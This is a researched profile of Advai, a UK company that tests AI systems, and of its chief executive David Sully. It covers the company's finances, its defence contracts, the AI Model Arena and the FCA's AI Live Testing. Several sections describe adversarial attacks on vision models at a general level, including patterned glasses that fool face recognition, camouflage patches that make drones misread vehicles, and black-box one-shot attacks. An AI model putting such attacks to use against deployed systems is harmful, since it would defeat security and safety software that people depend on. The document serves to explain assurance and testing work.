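# David Sully: from UK diplomat to head of the AI testing company Advai

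## Who is David Sully, and how did a British diplomat come to run an AI testing company?

David Sully is co-founder and chief executive of Advai, a London company that tests other organisations' AI systems for weaknesses. He and Chris Jefferson, who runs the technical side, started it in March 2020. Before that, Sully was a UK diplomat for more than ten years, according to his Singapore FinTech Festival speaker biography. Advai has since worked for the Ministry of Defence and for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial firms.

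A bank that buys software to check customers' faces against their passports, or an army that buys software to pick out vehicles in drone footage, usually relies on the seller to say how well it works. The seller knows the product best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Advai sells independent assessments of such software. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has chapters on the challenges facing the market for these assessments and on possible ways to support it.

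### Assurance, robustness and adversarial attacks

AI assurance means testing and documenting an AI system so that others can judge whether it is fit for a stated use. Software that sorts holiday photographs well enough, for example, may be unfit to protect a bank account. Third-party assurance is done by an organisation that neither built the system nor is buying it, and Advai says it is such an organisation. *Advai*, an exhibitor entry for the trade event London Tech Week, describes the company as "the UK leader" in the field, but the entry is advertising copy and gives no ranking.

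Much of the testing concerns robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when its inputs differ from those it was built and tested on. A phone that unlocks for its owner in a bright office but not at dusk, or not after the owner grows a beard, has a robustness problem, even though nobody has attacked it.

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system give a wrong answer. The consultancy Wavestone's 2022 survey of British cyber-security start-ups describes an attacker who wears glasses covered with rainbow-patterned stickers in front of a face-recognition system. A person would still recognise the attacker, but the software would match the attacker's face to the victim's and unlock.

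The trick works because such software converts the picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the one on file. An attacker who finds a pattern that shifts the numbers far enough towards the victim's can pass, however little the two people look alike. Sully made the general point on a podcast in 2022. According to *Emerging Pod E2* (Carruthers, 2022), a summary of the conversation for Advai's website, he explained that small changes of filter or texture can dramatically alter how a computer vision system (AI that identifies or locates things in images or video) identifies an object.

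Advai's entry in a government catalogue of suppliers, Digital Marketplace's *ADVAI LTD*, defines the company's research field as manipulating, deceiving or disrupting AI "using only the inputs to the system". Unlike an ordinary hacker, the person in the patterned glasses never has to break into the bank's computers, so the usual defences against break-ins are little help. A tester can use the same methods to find out how far an input has to change before the system fails.

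### A diplomatic career, from speaker biographies

The Singapore FinTech Festival's biography of Sully gives the fullest account of his time in government. It lists four areas of work: technology, multilateral arms control (negotiations among several states over limits on weapons), future threats, and projects involving several government departments. Other events have given shorter descriptions. ISG, a technology research firm, told its audience in 2024 that Sully had ten years' experience as a diplomat "dealing with technology challenges, international negotiations and cross-government projects". For its October 2025 conference in London, FinTech Connect mentioned only "diplomatic missions for the UK Government for over 10 years".

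On Advai's website, Carruthers (2023), in *Proud to announce our selection for the Made Smarter Innovation Alley cohort*, credits Sully with extensive experience at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the name of Britain's foreign ministry until 2020. The podcast summary from the year before also mentions the Foreign Office, along with a background in headhunting (recruiting people for specialist or senior jobs) that appears in none of the event biographies. The summary gives no employer for the headhunting and doesn't specify whether it came before or after the diplomacy.

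These accounts agree, but that is weaker support than it seems, because conference organisers normally print what a speaker's company sends them. Only the Singapore biography mentions the work on arms control and future threats, and the only evidence for the headhunting is half a sentence. The one government source is *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, an April 2025 case study by the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), the UK body that funds early-stage defence and security technology. On his earlier career, it says only that Sully "brought public sector experience" to the problem. None of these sources gives his education, postings or dates of service. If he did serve for more than ten years before Advai was founded, he had joined by early 2010.

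According to ISG, Sully's diplomatic work taught him how regulation and day-to-day operations shape the adoption of new technology, and along the way he "noticed a lack of AI assurance mechanisms".

### The founding of Advai

Sully and Jefferson became directors of Advai on 31 March 2020, the day it was incorporated, according to Companies House, the UK's company register. The register lists the company's business as IT consultancy, technical testing and analysis, and research and experimental development. DASA began funding its research the same year.

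Sully described the gap in the market to DASA in much the same terms as ISG had used. Everyone was talking about the value AI would unlock, he said, but "nobody was asking what happens when AI goes wrong", or what the causes were. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, since university researchers had been publishing adversarial attacks for several years before 2020. The remark is more believable about the companies and ministries that were then starting to buy AI, which a diplomat dealing with technology would have met. Both versions of the story date from four or five years after the event, when Advai could use it to build its reputation.

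DASA gives the company's mission as "We don't make AI - we break it", and Advai used the same line to head its London Tech Week entry. Advai chose not to sell AI models of its own. A firm that did would have to test either its own products or its competitors', and customers could reasonably doubt the results in both cases. Advai has also helped defend AI systems. The product Wavestone saw in 2022 included a kind of filter that removed adversarial attacks from inputs before they reached the customer's AI, along with measurements of the AI's robustness. By about 2024, when Advai exhibited at London Tech Week, it was selling a consulting service to assess how ready an organisation was for AI, a set of testing tools for developers, and a dashboard that presents the results to managers who are not data scientists.

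In the founders' biographies, only Jefferson has technical credentials. The Anchor Group, an events organiser, says Jefferson, the chief technology officer, has a master's degree in AI and machine learning and over 15 years in IT, much of it spent installing risk-management systems for global financial institutions. Jefferson leads the research team that looks for the ways AI models fail. *Supercharging AI through an innovative data partnership* (2025) provides outside confirmation that Jefferson is a co-founder. It was published by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, where Advai has run models on very large datasets. The *Advai careers* page on the jobs site Wellfound lists only Sully and Jefferson as founders.

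As far as public sources show, Sully's role is to run the company and speak for it to customers, judges, conference audiences and the press. By October 2023 Advai also had a chief researcher, Damian Ruck, whose academic background is in computational social science. Neither Sully nor Jefferson has explained in any of these sources how they met or which of them first had the idea.

### Start-up programmes and prizes

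In its early years, Advai joined several programmes that give British start-ups advice and contacts. *Cyber Innovation Den UK* (Carruthers, 2021) is, despite its title, about the Creative Destruction Lab, which mentors young science and technology companies and had Advai in its 2020/2021 intake. In September 2023 Advai joined Grow London Global, a programme backed by the Mayor of London that helps firms sell abroad. *Advai joins the latest Grow London Cohort!* (Carruthers, 2023) looked forward to a trade mission to New York. A month later Sully judged a start-up contest run by the trade association techUK, and *Cyber Innovation Den UK* (Carruthers, 2023) reflected on Advai's progress from start-up to "one of UK's leading AI Safety firms".

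Places on such programmes go to companies that selectors find promising. They are no measure of sales.

Wavestone's 2022 radar is the most useful of the early notices because Wavestone mentions no stake in Advai and explains how it made its choices. It interviewed 57 British start-ups, each no more than seven years old and with at most 35 full-time staff, and singled out two: Advai and RKVST, which used blockchain to record where software components come from. Wavestone liked Advai because AI was making more decisions every day and few people were paying attention to AI security. Its verdict was tentative and ended in a question mark: Advai "could be a first step in AI algorithm protection and assurance?"

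Advai took part in two competitions in 2024. In the spring it was a regional finalist in Rising Stars, a contest for young technology companies run by Tech Nation, a start-up support organisation. The next round was a semi-final, after which ten national winners would be chosen. Both founders were in the United States for trade events, so the company's product lead, Ben Fawcett, gave the four-slide pitch.

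In June, Sully pitched in person at the London heat of a competition run by the accountancy firm KPMG. Advai came second to Spinview, and Carruthers (2024) announced this as a win in *Advai wins second in KPMG Innovator in the UK London heat*. According to BusinessCloud (2024), nearly 400 companies entered the competition, KPMG shortlisted 80 for eight heats, and only the winner of each heat went on to the national final. Advai was therefore in roughly the top fifth of entrants and beat all but one of perhaps ten companies in its heat, but did not reach the final.

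Advai's *Company News*, a list of the company's public appearances, deserves somewhat less weight for the same reason. Six of its thirty entries between July 2022 and December 2025 concern one event, the company's selection in October 2023 to work with a government AI taskforce. Another reports that an Advai manager won an award for replying to every job applicant.

### Money, staff and ownership

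In May 2024 Advai still called itself "a bootstrapped business", meaning one that grows on its founders' money and its own income instead of investors' capital. Carruthers (2024) used the phrase in *Advai a regional finalist for Tech Nation's Rising Star competition* and added that the company was fairly new to venture capital. DASA's research funding does not quite fit the label, but public money of that kind does not by itself give the funder a share of the company.

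Advai's filed accounts are the firmest evidence of its size. The data service Endole's *Advai Ltd* page gives the figures for the year to March 2025 and the change from the year before. The figures in the earlier column here are the 2025 figures minus that change.

| At 31 March | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 15 | 21 |
| Cash in bank | £329,000 | £144,000 |
| Total assets | £806,000 | £1.17 million |
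| Total liabilities | £168,000 | £428,000 |
| Net assets | £638,000 | £746,000 |

The company added six employees in a year, an increase of 40%, while its cash fell by more than half, to about £6,800 per employee. The rise in total assets must therefore have come from something other than cash. The *Advai Ltd* page on CorpSignals, a second data service, lists current assets of £1,090,528, which fits only the 2025 balance sheet. Roughly £947,000 of that was not cash. In a business of this type, it was most likely unpaid customer bills or tax credits, though the summary figures are not detailed enough to confirm this.

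These figures also don't show whether Advai makes a profit. Endole lists no turnover for either year. Net assets grew by £108,000, but the company issued new shares in February 2025, within the same accounting year, and money from those shares would raise net assets just as a profit would. It issued more shares in July 2025. Endole's summary doesn't give the buyers or the price. It puts the number of shareholders at four and doesn't name any outside investor. It lists Sully and Jefferson as the two people with significant control, which in Advai's case means that each holds more than a quarter of the company.

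Advai signed a contract with the Financial Conduct Authority on 22 September 2025, worth £280,560 before VAT over about nine months, according to Find a Tender, the government's register of public contracts. The regulator received 141 tenders, took seven to the final stage and chose one supplier, according to the award notice. The contract is substantial for a company with net assets of under £750,000. It is also stronger evidence of Advai's standing than second place in a KPMG heat, because the regulator was spending its own budget.

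The only director besides Advai's two founders has been Jonathan Luff, who also has a role at a firm called Cylon Investments. He joined the board in October 2022 and resigned on 4 December 2025. The filings include no reason for his resignation and no record of Cylon investing in Advai. CorpSignals still listed the company as active, with two directors and two controlling owners, after its annual confirmation statement of 5 May 2026. There appear to be no news reports from 2026 of a funding round, a sale or a new chief executive. Advai's accounts for the year to March 2026, due by 31 December 2026, should show whether the company kept hiring and what happened to its cash.

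## What did Advai build with defence and government research support?

From 2020, DASA paid Advai to find ways to attack and defend AI systems. The first projects dealt with computer vision and natural language processing (software that works with written or spoken language). DASA describes the aim as confusing an AI system in ways that people would not notice. It does not give prices or results for these early projects.

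Two later awards are better documented. *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts*, DASA's list of awards for the financial year 2022–23, includes £296,415 for Advai to create a "one shot" attack on computer vision systems and £314,434 to create physical patches that manipulate such systems. The first contract ran from September 2022 to September 2023, according to Contracts Finder (2022), a government website that publishes public contracts. Contracts Finder (2023) dates the second from January to December 2023. The buyer was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency. The two contracts totalled £610,849, nearly as much as Advai's net assets in March 2024.

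### How a pattern can hide a van

A person recognises a van by its overall shape, its wheels and windows, and the road it is standing on. A computer vision model has no such background knowledge. During training, a computer adjusts the model until it labels a large collection of photographs correctly, and the model can come to rely on any feature that helps, including fine textures or combinations of pixels that people ignore. A pattern on a van can therefore change the model's answer if it has features the model associates with trees, or if it overwhelms the features the model associates with vans, even though a person would still see a van.

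Sully told DASA that an AI-based drone "might read a van as a tree", or miss a vehicle altogether. Other researchers had already made physical objects that cause such errors. In 2017, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a neural network classified as a rifle from almost every angle, according to an online textbook from eCampusOntario.

Attacking a model with a printed pattern is harder than doing so with an altered image file. Someone who alters the file controls every pixel that reaches the model, but haze, shadow and the camera overhead all affect how a pattern on the roof of a van appears. Du and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, studied the effects of such conditions, including lighting, weather and distance, and still found a "palpable threat" to systems that process satellite imagery.

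Patches can also be easy to spot. IQT, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, did some early work on patches in overhead images. It reported in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that they could fool detection software but were easy to find, and it questioned whether they counted as camouflage at all. In 2025, Sully said Advai could avoid "visually-jarring patches" by making its textures resemble existing patterns. That would help against a human observer, but perhaps not against software trained to look for patches.

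### White-box and black-box attacks

Sully also said that Advai could produce these textures using both white-box and black-box methods. In white-box work, the attacker or tester can see the model's internal workings and calculate how a small change to an image would shift the answer. In black-box work, they have only the inputs and outputs. Advai's *Research overview* describes black-box assessments as needing no knowledge of the model's design or training data and relying on "transferable, one-shot attacks". A transferable attack works on models other than the one it was developed on, because models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features. The "one shot" contract of 2022 was therefore probably about black-box attacks, although its title doesn't specify this.

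Black-box success matters more in the field because an army seldom has a copy of the software in an enemy's drone. It also can't count on repeated attempts, since a failed one could result in the loss of a vehicle and its crew. Commercial testers have a milder version of this problem, because a supplier may let them run images through its product but refuse to share the model.

### Results that are public, and results that are not

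Neither Dstl nor Advai appears to have published success rates or field-trial results from these contracts. Dstl's *Schedule of Requirements* for the one-shot attack lists five deliverables, but Dstl has blacked out the description, delivery date and individual price of each. Dstl (2023) did the same in its purchase order for the patches. The order's terms forbid Advai to talk to the media about the contract without written consent, so the lack of published results is not evidence that the patches failed. By April 2025, Advai was finishing a second phase of the patch work with Dstl, so the agency presumably saw some promise in the first.

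A former Advai researcher gives the fullest description of this kind of work in *3D Adversarial Camouflage*. The team wanted a vehicle pattern that looked like plausible military camouflage and caused well-known detection models to make mistakes at different distances, in different light and through cameras of different resolution. According to the researcher, the team achieved "the highest recorded 3D physical adversarial attack on object detectors". The researcher gives no success rate or earlier record for comparison, and omits how the team built and tested the patterns, citing a non-disclosure agreement. The page doesn't name Dstl as the client, though the project closely matches the one Sully described to DASA.

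Advai has been more open about a purely digital test sponsored by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-security agency. In *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models*, Carruthers (2024) explains that Advai attacked five open-source object detectors using images from COCO, a standard public collection of photographs. It changed each pixel by 1% of its range, or two or three steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see. YOLOv5 withstood the attacks worst and DETR best, though Carruthers cautioned that the order could differ in other situations.

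The same project tested JPEG compression as a simple defence. Compression shrinks an image file by discarding some of its detail, and here it also removed most of the attack's effect. Comparing a detector's answers before and after compression also helped to identify tampered images. But Carruthers warned that the defence works only against attackers who use the model's internals, and may do less in a black-box attack. Advai's published defence would probably also do little against a printed texture, the attack that Sully says Advai can carry out, because the pattern is much coarser than the detail that compression removes.

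### The move to language models

In October 2023 Advai won a contract from the Frontier AI Taskforce. The British government had announced the taskforce that April, with an initial £100 million, to study the most advanced AI models. North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) reprints the government's statement on three new contractors: Advai, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the AI company Faculty. They were to study how far AI could make people more capable in specialist subjects, and the risks surrounding existing safeguards.

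The government didn't specify who would do what. Carruthers (2023), in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, describes Advai's task as exploring the limitations and vulnerabilities of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and the security implications. Advai most likely worked on the safeguards, given its background in making models fail.

The government planned to use the findings at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at the start of November, about two weeks after the announcement. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) promised ten-minute demonstrations there on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. By then it had 11 partner organisations, and it didn't credit any of the demonstrations to a particular one. Advai's findings do not seem to be public.

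The taskforce's work continued in the AI Safety Institute, which the government launched at the summit. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Sully had hoped for "an enduring relationship" with the taskforce. Advai later added a note about the successor body to its announcement, without mentioning any further work for that body.

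In May 2024 Advai and EPCC, the Edinburgh supercomputing centre, announced a partnership to supply the large amount of computing power needed to test large language models. EPCC (2024) described Advai as an early commercial user of its Edinburgh International Data Facility, a £110 million investment over ten years, and said the company had been giving its support team useful feedback. Sully called the partnership an "exciting opportunity" to show what Advai's assurance technology could do during a historic advance in computing. Seven months earlier, he had welcomed the taskforce contract in almost the same words, but had also called the technology "world leading". Neither announcement contains a test result. Advai also lists an April 2024 contribution by its chief researcher, Damian Ruck, to an AI safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons.

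DASA says its early funding gave Advai a head start on language models. It dates the generative AI boom to 2021, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than two years after Advai's first projects on language software, which supports the claim more strongly than DASA's own chronology does. It is harder to judge, without results, how much of that research carried over to chatbots.

### What an assessment contains

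Advai says the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, selected eight Advai use cases in December 2023 for its online collection of AI assurance techniques. Organisations can upload their own cases to the collection, so an entry is not an official endorsement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists one Advai case in its own catalogue, in collaboration with the British government.

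The OECD's *Advai: Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* describes how Advai assesses an object detector. Some of the tests imitate conditions that occur naturally but rarely. Testers add camera noise, change the lighting or rotate the picture to find the point at which the detector becomes unreliable. Advai gives the example of fog in California, which is uncommon enough that a model's training data may include too few foggy scenes for it to work reliably in fog. Its developer can then add artificial fog to ordinary Californian scenes and use the results as extra training data.

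Other tests are adversarial. Testers take trusted images and work out which subtle changes would do the most damage. Advai argues that this measures general robustness as well as resistance to attack, because testers can set limits on the changes. This is reasonable up to a point, because a detector that survives the worst small change should survive milder ones of the same kind. But fog alters the whole image, so a detector could withstand tiny hostile changes and still miss a car in fog. Advai offers no data on how well results on one kind of test predict results on the other.

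The work covers the training data, the model before deployment and the model in use. Advai acknowledges that its tests can't cover every attack, especially new ones, and that making a model more resilient may make it less accurate. The recommended changes may also need more computing power. Any update to the model or its data calls for a fresh assessment, so a report from before the update is of limited use to a buyer. The entry names no client and includes no measurements, so it is more a description of a method than a case study.

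By about 2024, public bodies could buy Advai's testing software for £30,000 per licence per month, according to Advai's entry in a government catalogue of cloud services. The entry covers both image software and language models. In it, Advai wrote that there were "no known market equivalents" for stress testing and red teaming AI (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). That claim is hard to reconcile with the taskforce's list of partners, which included Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates language models for dangerous failures.

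### The Army and the ministers

Advai announced in February 2024 that it would teach the Army about adversarial AI. It also served as an examiner at that year's Defence Cyber Marvel, a competition in which teams practise stopping cyber-attacks. *Royal Navy Teams with Japanese Forces for Counter-Cyber Attack Exercise* (Wylie, 2024) reports that 41 teams from 17 nations took part.

In *Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities*, Carruthers (2024) describes the scenario, in which teams discovered an enemy laptop containing object detection and face recognition models. The enemy could use these models to identify allied bases, equipment and troops, and the teams had to turn the discovery to their advantage. Capturing the laptop gave them white-box access to the models, which an army would usually lack.

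Captain Abbygayle Kirtley then demonstrated Advai's technology on stage. A model learned to recognise several members of the audience on live video. Kirtley then applied a digital filter to the video, and the model stopped recognising them, although the picture looked the same to everyone in the room. Using this method to hide from an enemy's camera would require access to its video feed, which a printed pattern does not need.

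Carruthers added that Advai's researchers "have never once failed to find an exploitable weakness" in the AI systems they attack. The claim would mean more if it included how many systems they attacked and how serious the weaknesses were.

On 26 March 2025 Advai demonstrated its technology to the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, at Wellington Barracks in London. DASA's case study on Advai, published six days later, doesn't describe what the ministers saw or how they responded.

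### DASA's larger claims

The case study is partly an advertisement for DASA. DASA credits its own and Dstl's money with helping to build "the UK's first dedicated AI assurance capability", and Sully uses the case study to argue for more state support. DASA also writes that Advai's work "has influenced national policy" and contributed to a framework for AI security at the Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It names neither the policy nor the framework. Advai certainly had the chance to influence officials through the taskforce and the assurance catalogue, but supplying a government with research and examples is a smaller achievement than changing its policy. The taskforce's progress report mentions Advai only in a list of partners.

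DASA described Advai as "a UK leader in military and commercial AI safety". When the Ministry of Defence later bought technical support for the Defence AI Centre, which helps the armed forces adopt AI, it gave Advai the data science contract and the consultancy Deloitte the one for AI assurance, according to the ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025). The ministry chose five companies in December 2025, from 49 tenders, and the contracts were worth £17.5 million in total. It didn't publish who bid for which contract, so Advai may never have competed with Deloitte for the assurance work.

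## What does Advai now test for the Ministry of Defence and the financial regulator?

Under its early defence contracts, Advai looked for ways to make AI fail. In its newer public work, it compares rival suppliers' models for the Ministry of Defence and, for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), helps banks and insurers test AI they are about to put into use.

### From a Royal Navy comparison to the AI Model Arena

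The comparisons started when the Royal Navy worked with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on public-sector data problems, to test models from several suppliers side by side. This was the ministry's first independent test of its kind, according to *Launching the AI Model Arena*, a November 2025 news story from the Defence AI Centre. The centre does not give the test's date, task, number of models or results.

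Advai then adapted the Navy platform into the AI Model Arena, which runs the same tests on different suppliers' models. It partnered with the Defence AI Centre and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund that backs security technology. In *The AI Model Arena*, Fawcett (2025) gives Advai's view of the problem, which was that officials had relied on experts to review complex systems one at a time, while suppliers arrived with "slick demos" and little evidence.

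A round of testing begins when someone in defence has a job for AI, such as spotting objects in images or retrieving information. Advai works with that customer to design tests that will produce the evidence a buyer needs. Suppliers submit trained models through a common API (a standard connection between computer programs), and every model takes the same tests. The results appear on a secure dashboard with a live leaderboard. Suppliers receive feedback to help them improve their models, and procurement teams look further into the most promising models, which undergo more thorough testing before anyone uses them.

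The Defence AI Centre lists four criteria: performance, reliability, robustness and security. Fawcett explains reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as the same in edge conditions, and security as the same under attack. For a vehicle detector, the three conditions might be clear daylight, thick fog and a van painted to fool the software. Fawcett doesn't define performance, but it presumably means how often the model gets the task right. It needs its own score because a model can be consistently wrong.

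Fawcett denies that the Arena is a benchmark, meaning a fixed test on which developers compare models. Fawcett argues that suppliers can train a model to do well on a known benchmark without making it dependable in the field. The Arena's tests vary the conditions and imitate a particular military task, which should make the scores more relevant to a buyer. But a leaderboard based on identical tests is still a benchmark in the ordinary sense, and it has the same weakness if suppliers can study their feedback and resubmit. The usual remedy is to keep some test data back for a final round, but Fawcett doesn't say whether Advai does this.

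According to the Defence AI Centre, the Arena can assess up to 100 models simultaneously, but neither the centre nor Advai has published how many models have been tested. Advai claims that, for less than the cost of a traditional pilot, an organisation can evaluate "up to 20 times more models, in half the time". Fawcett does not identify the pilot used for comparison or give any costs. The ratio may come from comparing a pilot of five models with the Arena's maximum of 100, but this is only a guess.

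A pilot also differs from automated testing in that it tries a product with its intended users and equipment. It can reveal that soldiers ignore the product's warnings or that it drains the vehicle's battery. The Defence AI Centre says the Arena comes before "more comprehensive testing", but also expects it ultimately to give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques". The first description is easier to believe. Automated tests can reject weak models cheaply, so the ministry can spend its pilot money on fewer, better candidates.

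### How the expected conditions change the winner

An invented example shows why a buyer needs more than one score. Suppose two models detect vehicles in drone footage. Model A is right on 96% of clean images but on only 60% of images degraded by fog, dust or a poor video link. Model B is right on 92% of clean images and 85% of degraded ones. In a test using only clean images, Model A would score four points higher.

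The better choice in the field depends on the share of images that are degraded, *d*. A's accuracy is 36 points lower on degraded images, so its overall accuracy in per cent is 96 − 36*d*. B's is only seven points lower, so its overall accuracy is 92 − 7*d*. The two are equal when 29*d* = 4, so B is more accurate when more than about 13.8% of the images are degraded.

| Share of degraded images | Model A | Model B |
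|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| 13.8% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 88.5% |

A buyer who expects more than about one image in seven to be degraded should choose B. This assumes that every mistake does the same harm. If a mistake on a degraded image did twice as much harm, perhaps because soldiers can't see through the fog either and so can't correct it, the break-even share would fall to about 7.4%.

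An enemy who learned that the army had bought model A could also increase the share of bad images by using smoke or interfering with the video link. A forecast based on last year's weather would then be unreliable.

When a leaderboard ranks models by one overall score, the ranking depends on the mix of conditions tested, so the choice of mix can decide the winner. Neither the Defence AI Centre nor Fawcett explains how the Arena weights its criteria. Small leads may also be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 images, a model with a true accuracy of 92% would commonly score between 91% and 93%, and with 100 entrants, part of the leader's advantage could well come from the particular images in the test.

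### Launch and the drone-swarm competition

The Arena went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence* (2026), an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells on disputes between the armed forces and AI suppliers. The Defence AI Centre had aimed for that month.

By September the ministry was using the Arena for a competition on computer vision for drones. The winning software would help autonomous drones detect military objects on land while operating in a swarm. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the government announced in June 2026 with £100 million to get AI into use across the armed forces, is sponsoring the competition. The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

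The Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* (2026) sets out three stages, with indicative dates. In Stage 1, from 16 September to 11 October, suppliers would compete on a common dataset. In Stage 2, from 14 to 30 October, those who got through would work with military users on data that increasingly resembled the real task. The ministry would then begin its evaluations. In Stage 3, in early 2027, the chosen suppliers would develop their models rapidly and show that they are suitable for longer-term work.

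The ministry allowed three days between the end of Stage 1 and the start of Stage 2. This is some evidence that the Arena is fast, since it would be very hard for experts to review each entry by hand in that time. The later stages reduce the risk that a supplier wins by tuning its model to one dataset. Stotles' *UK4 Notice* (2026), a listing by a commercial tender-tracking service, puts the competition's value at £2.5 million, a figure the ministry's own description does not include.

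No scores, finalists or number of entrants appear to be public as of early December 2026. The ministry's description does not name Advai, though the competition runs on the platform Advai built. A few years earlier, Advai was designing patterns to hide vehicles from similar software.

### What the Arena leaves untested

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the Arena as a working pilot that deserves to become permanent. The Arena still lacked secure long-term funding, a published plan that suppliers could prepare for, and a defined way to use its results in checks after a model enters service.

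The most serious of these gaps is the lack of a link to later checks. CSIS warns that an AI system can pass its tests and still fail six months into use because the enemy adapts or the surroundings change. The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, requires continued monitoring, and fresh assurance when someone modifies a model. CSIS wants the Arena's scores to serve as a baseline, so that a drop in performance triggers a new evaluation.

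Hogan Lovells describes a fictional case in which better test data would not solve the problem. The armed forces buy a tool to sort sensor data for analysts. The supplier's terms forbid using it to select targets, but another contractor connects the tool to a second system, and its output becomes one of the inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The software may have worked exactly as it did in testing, but people used it differently. Hogan Lovells concludes that an evaluation before deployment can't settle such disputes by itself.

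### The December 2025 award

On 16 December 2025, five weeks after the Arena announcement, the ministry awarded the £17.5 million support package, which was split into five lots. Advai won the data science lot and Deloitte won the one for AI assurance. The other three went to the consultancy Capgemini (AI data and technology), Applied Data Science Partners (generative AI) and Rowden Technologies ("battlespace advantage").

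The £17.5 million covers all the lots, and the Ministry of Defence did not publish a value for each one. An equal split would give Advai £3.5 million, but there is no reason to assume one. The ministry also set the deal up as a framework agreement, where the headline figure is often a ceiling on spending.

The ministry calls the work "client-side" support. That normally means advising the buyer and helping it manage other suppliers, so Advai may now help the Defence AI Centre with its data science as well as run tests for it.

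### AI Live Testing in banks and insurers

In the FCA's programme, AI Live Testing, firms try AI in real markets with support from the regulator and Advai, and there is no leaderboard. Ed Towers, who heads the regulator's advanced analytics and data science unit, explains in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the FCA wants to examine the whole AI system. He includes the model, the setting in which a firm uses it, the people who oversee it, the controls on its inputs and outputs, and the firm's evaluation methods.

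The same language model could be harmless when an employee checks its draft reply to a complaint, and risky when it tells a customer in debt what to do and no one checks the advice. A score for the model alone would not distinguish between these uses.

The programme is for firms that have a mature prototype and plan to release it soon. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* lists three phases that firms go through: discovery, framework validation and AI system testing. Discovery covers what the AI is for, what result the firm wants from it and who is responsible for it. Framework validation, judging by its name, means checking the firm's plan for evaluating the system before the tests begin. The final phase includes a shared evaluation.

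The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents were unsure how good an AI system has to be. They asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or whether a firm needs 95%, and whether matching a human is sufficient. The answer depends on the task. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is suspicious and a detector is right 95% of the time on suspicious and innocent payments alike. About 50 of every 51 alerts would then be false. The detector might still be useful to a bank with enough staff to check the alerts, but it would do serious harm if it froze accounts automatically.

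Advai (2025) reported 52 applications for the first group in its press release on the programme. The FCA gave no total in its announcements of the two groups. 52 unregulated organisations also responded to the FCA's consultation. This may be a coincidence, or the two numbers may have been confused, so the figure is worth confirming.

The FCA (2025) named seven participants in the first group: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their projects involved services for ordinary customers, including help with debts, financial advice, complaints, and spending and saving decisions. The firms began work in October 2025.

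Eight more firms started testing in April 2026: Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, Scottish Widows, UBS and Palindrome (FCA, 2026). The FCA called them new firms, but Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, had also been in the first group, so 14 different firms have taken part. The second group's projects include detecting money laundering, checking customers' identities and "agentic payments", in which software makes payments on a customer's behalf.

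Sully welcomed the programme as a way to turn the industry's ambitions into "faster, fairer, more reliable services". No results from individual firms appear to be public, so it is too early to judge whether the programme has achieved this.

Advai's contract suggests that its part in each project is modest. Even if the £280,560 had covered only the first group, it would have come to about £40,000 a firm, not much more than the £30,000 Advai once listed for a month's use of its testing software. The contract was for about nine months from September 2025, but the second group is due to continue testing until the end of 2026. The FCA still described Advai as its technical partner for that group, which implies an extension or a further contract.

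On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. It draws on AI Live Testing, the FCA's supervision of firms, its wider contact with the industry and a separate scheme for earlier experiments, so it can't be used to judge the programme or Advai's work. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of the programme in the first quarter of 2027.

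### Can a tester sell other services to the same client?

In the Arena, Advai is a third party in the basic sense. Its client is the buyer, so it has little reason to overrate a weak product. Its independence is harder to judge when it comes to the other things it sells.

Advai could end up judging its own work. According to DASA, Advai's products include a system that can automatically retrain AI models in the field. If the ministry used that system on a supplier's model and then sent the model back to the Arena, Advai would be testing a model it had helped to make. The data science contract could cause the same problem if Advai prepared the data on which a supplier trained its model. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and the ministry hasn't published the tasks in Advai's lot.

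Advai could also sell to the suppliers it tests. It has sold testing tools to developers, and a supplier that has just done badly on robustness would be an obvious buyer. Even if Advai marked every entrant fairly, a rival might suspect that paying customers knew more about the tests. A ban on selling to current entrants would remove the suspicion, as would a public register of such sales. Neither the Defence AI Centre nor Fawcett mentions any such rule when describing the Arena.

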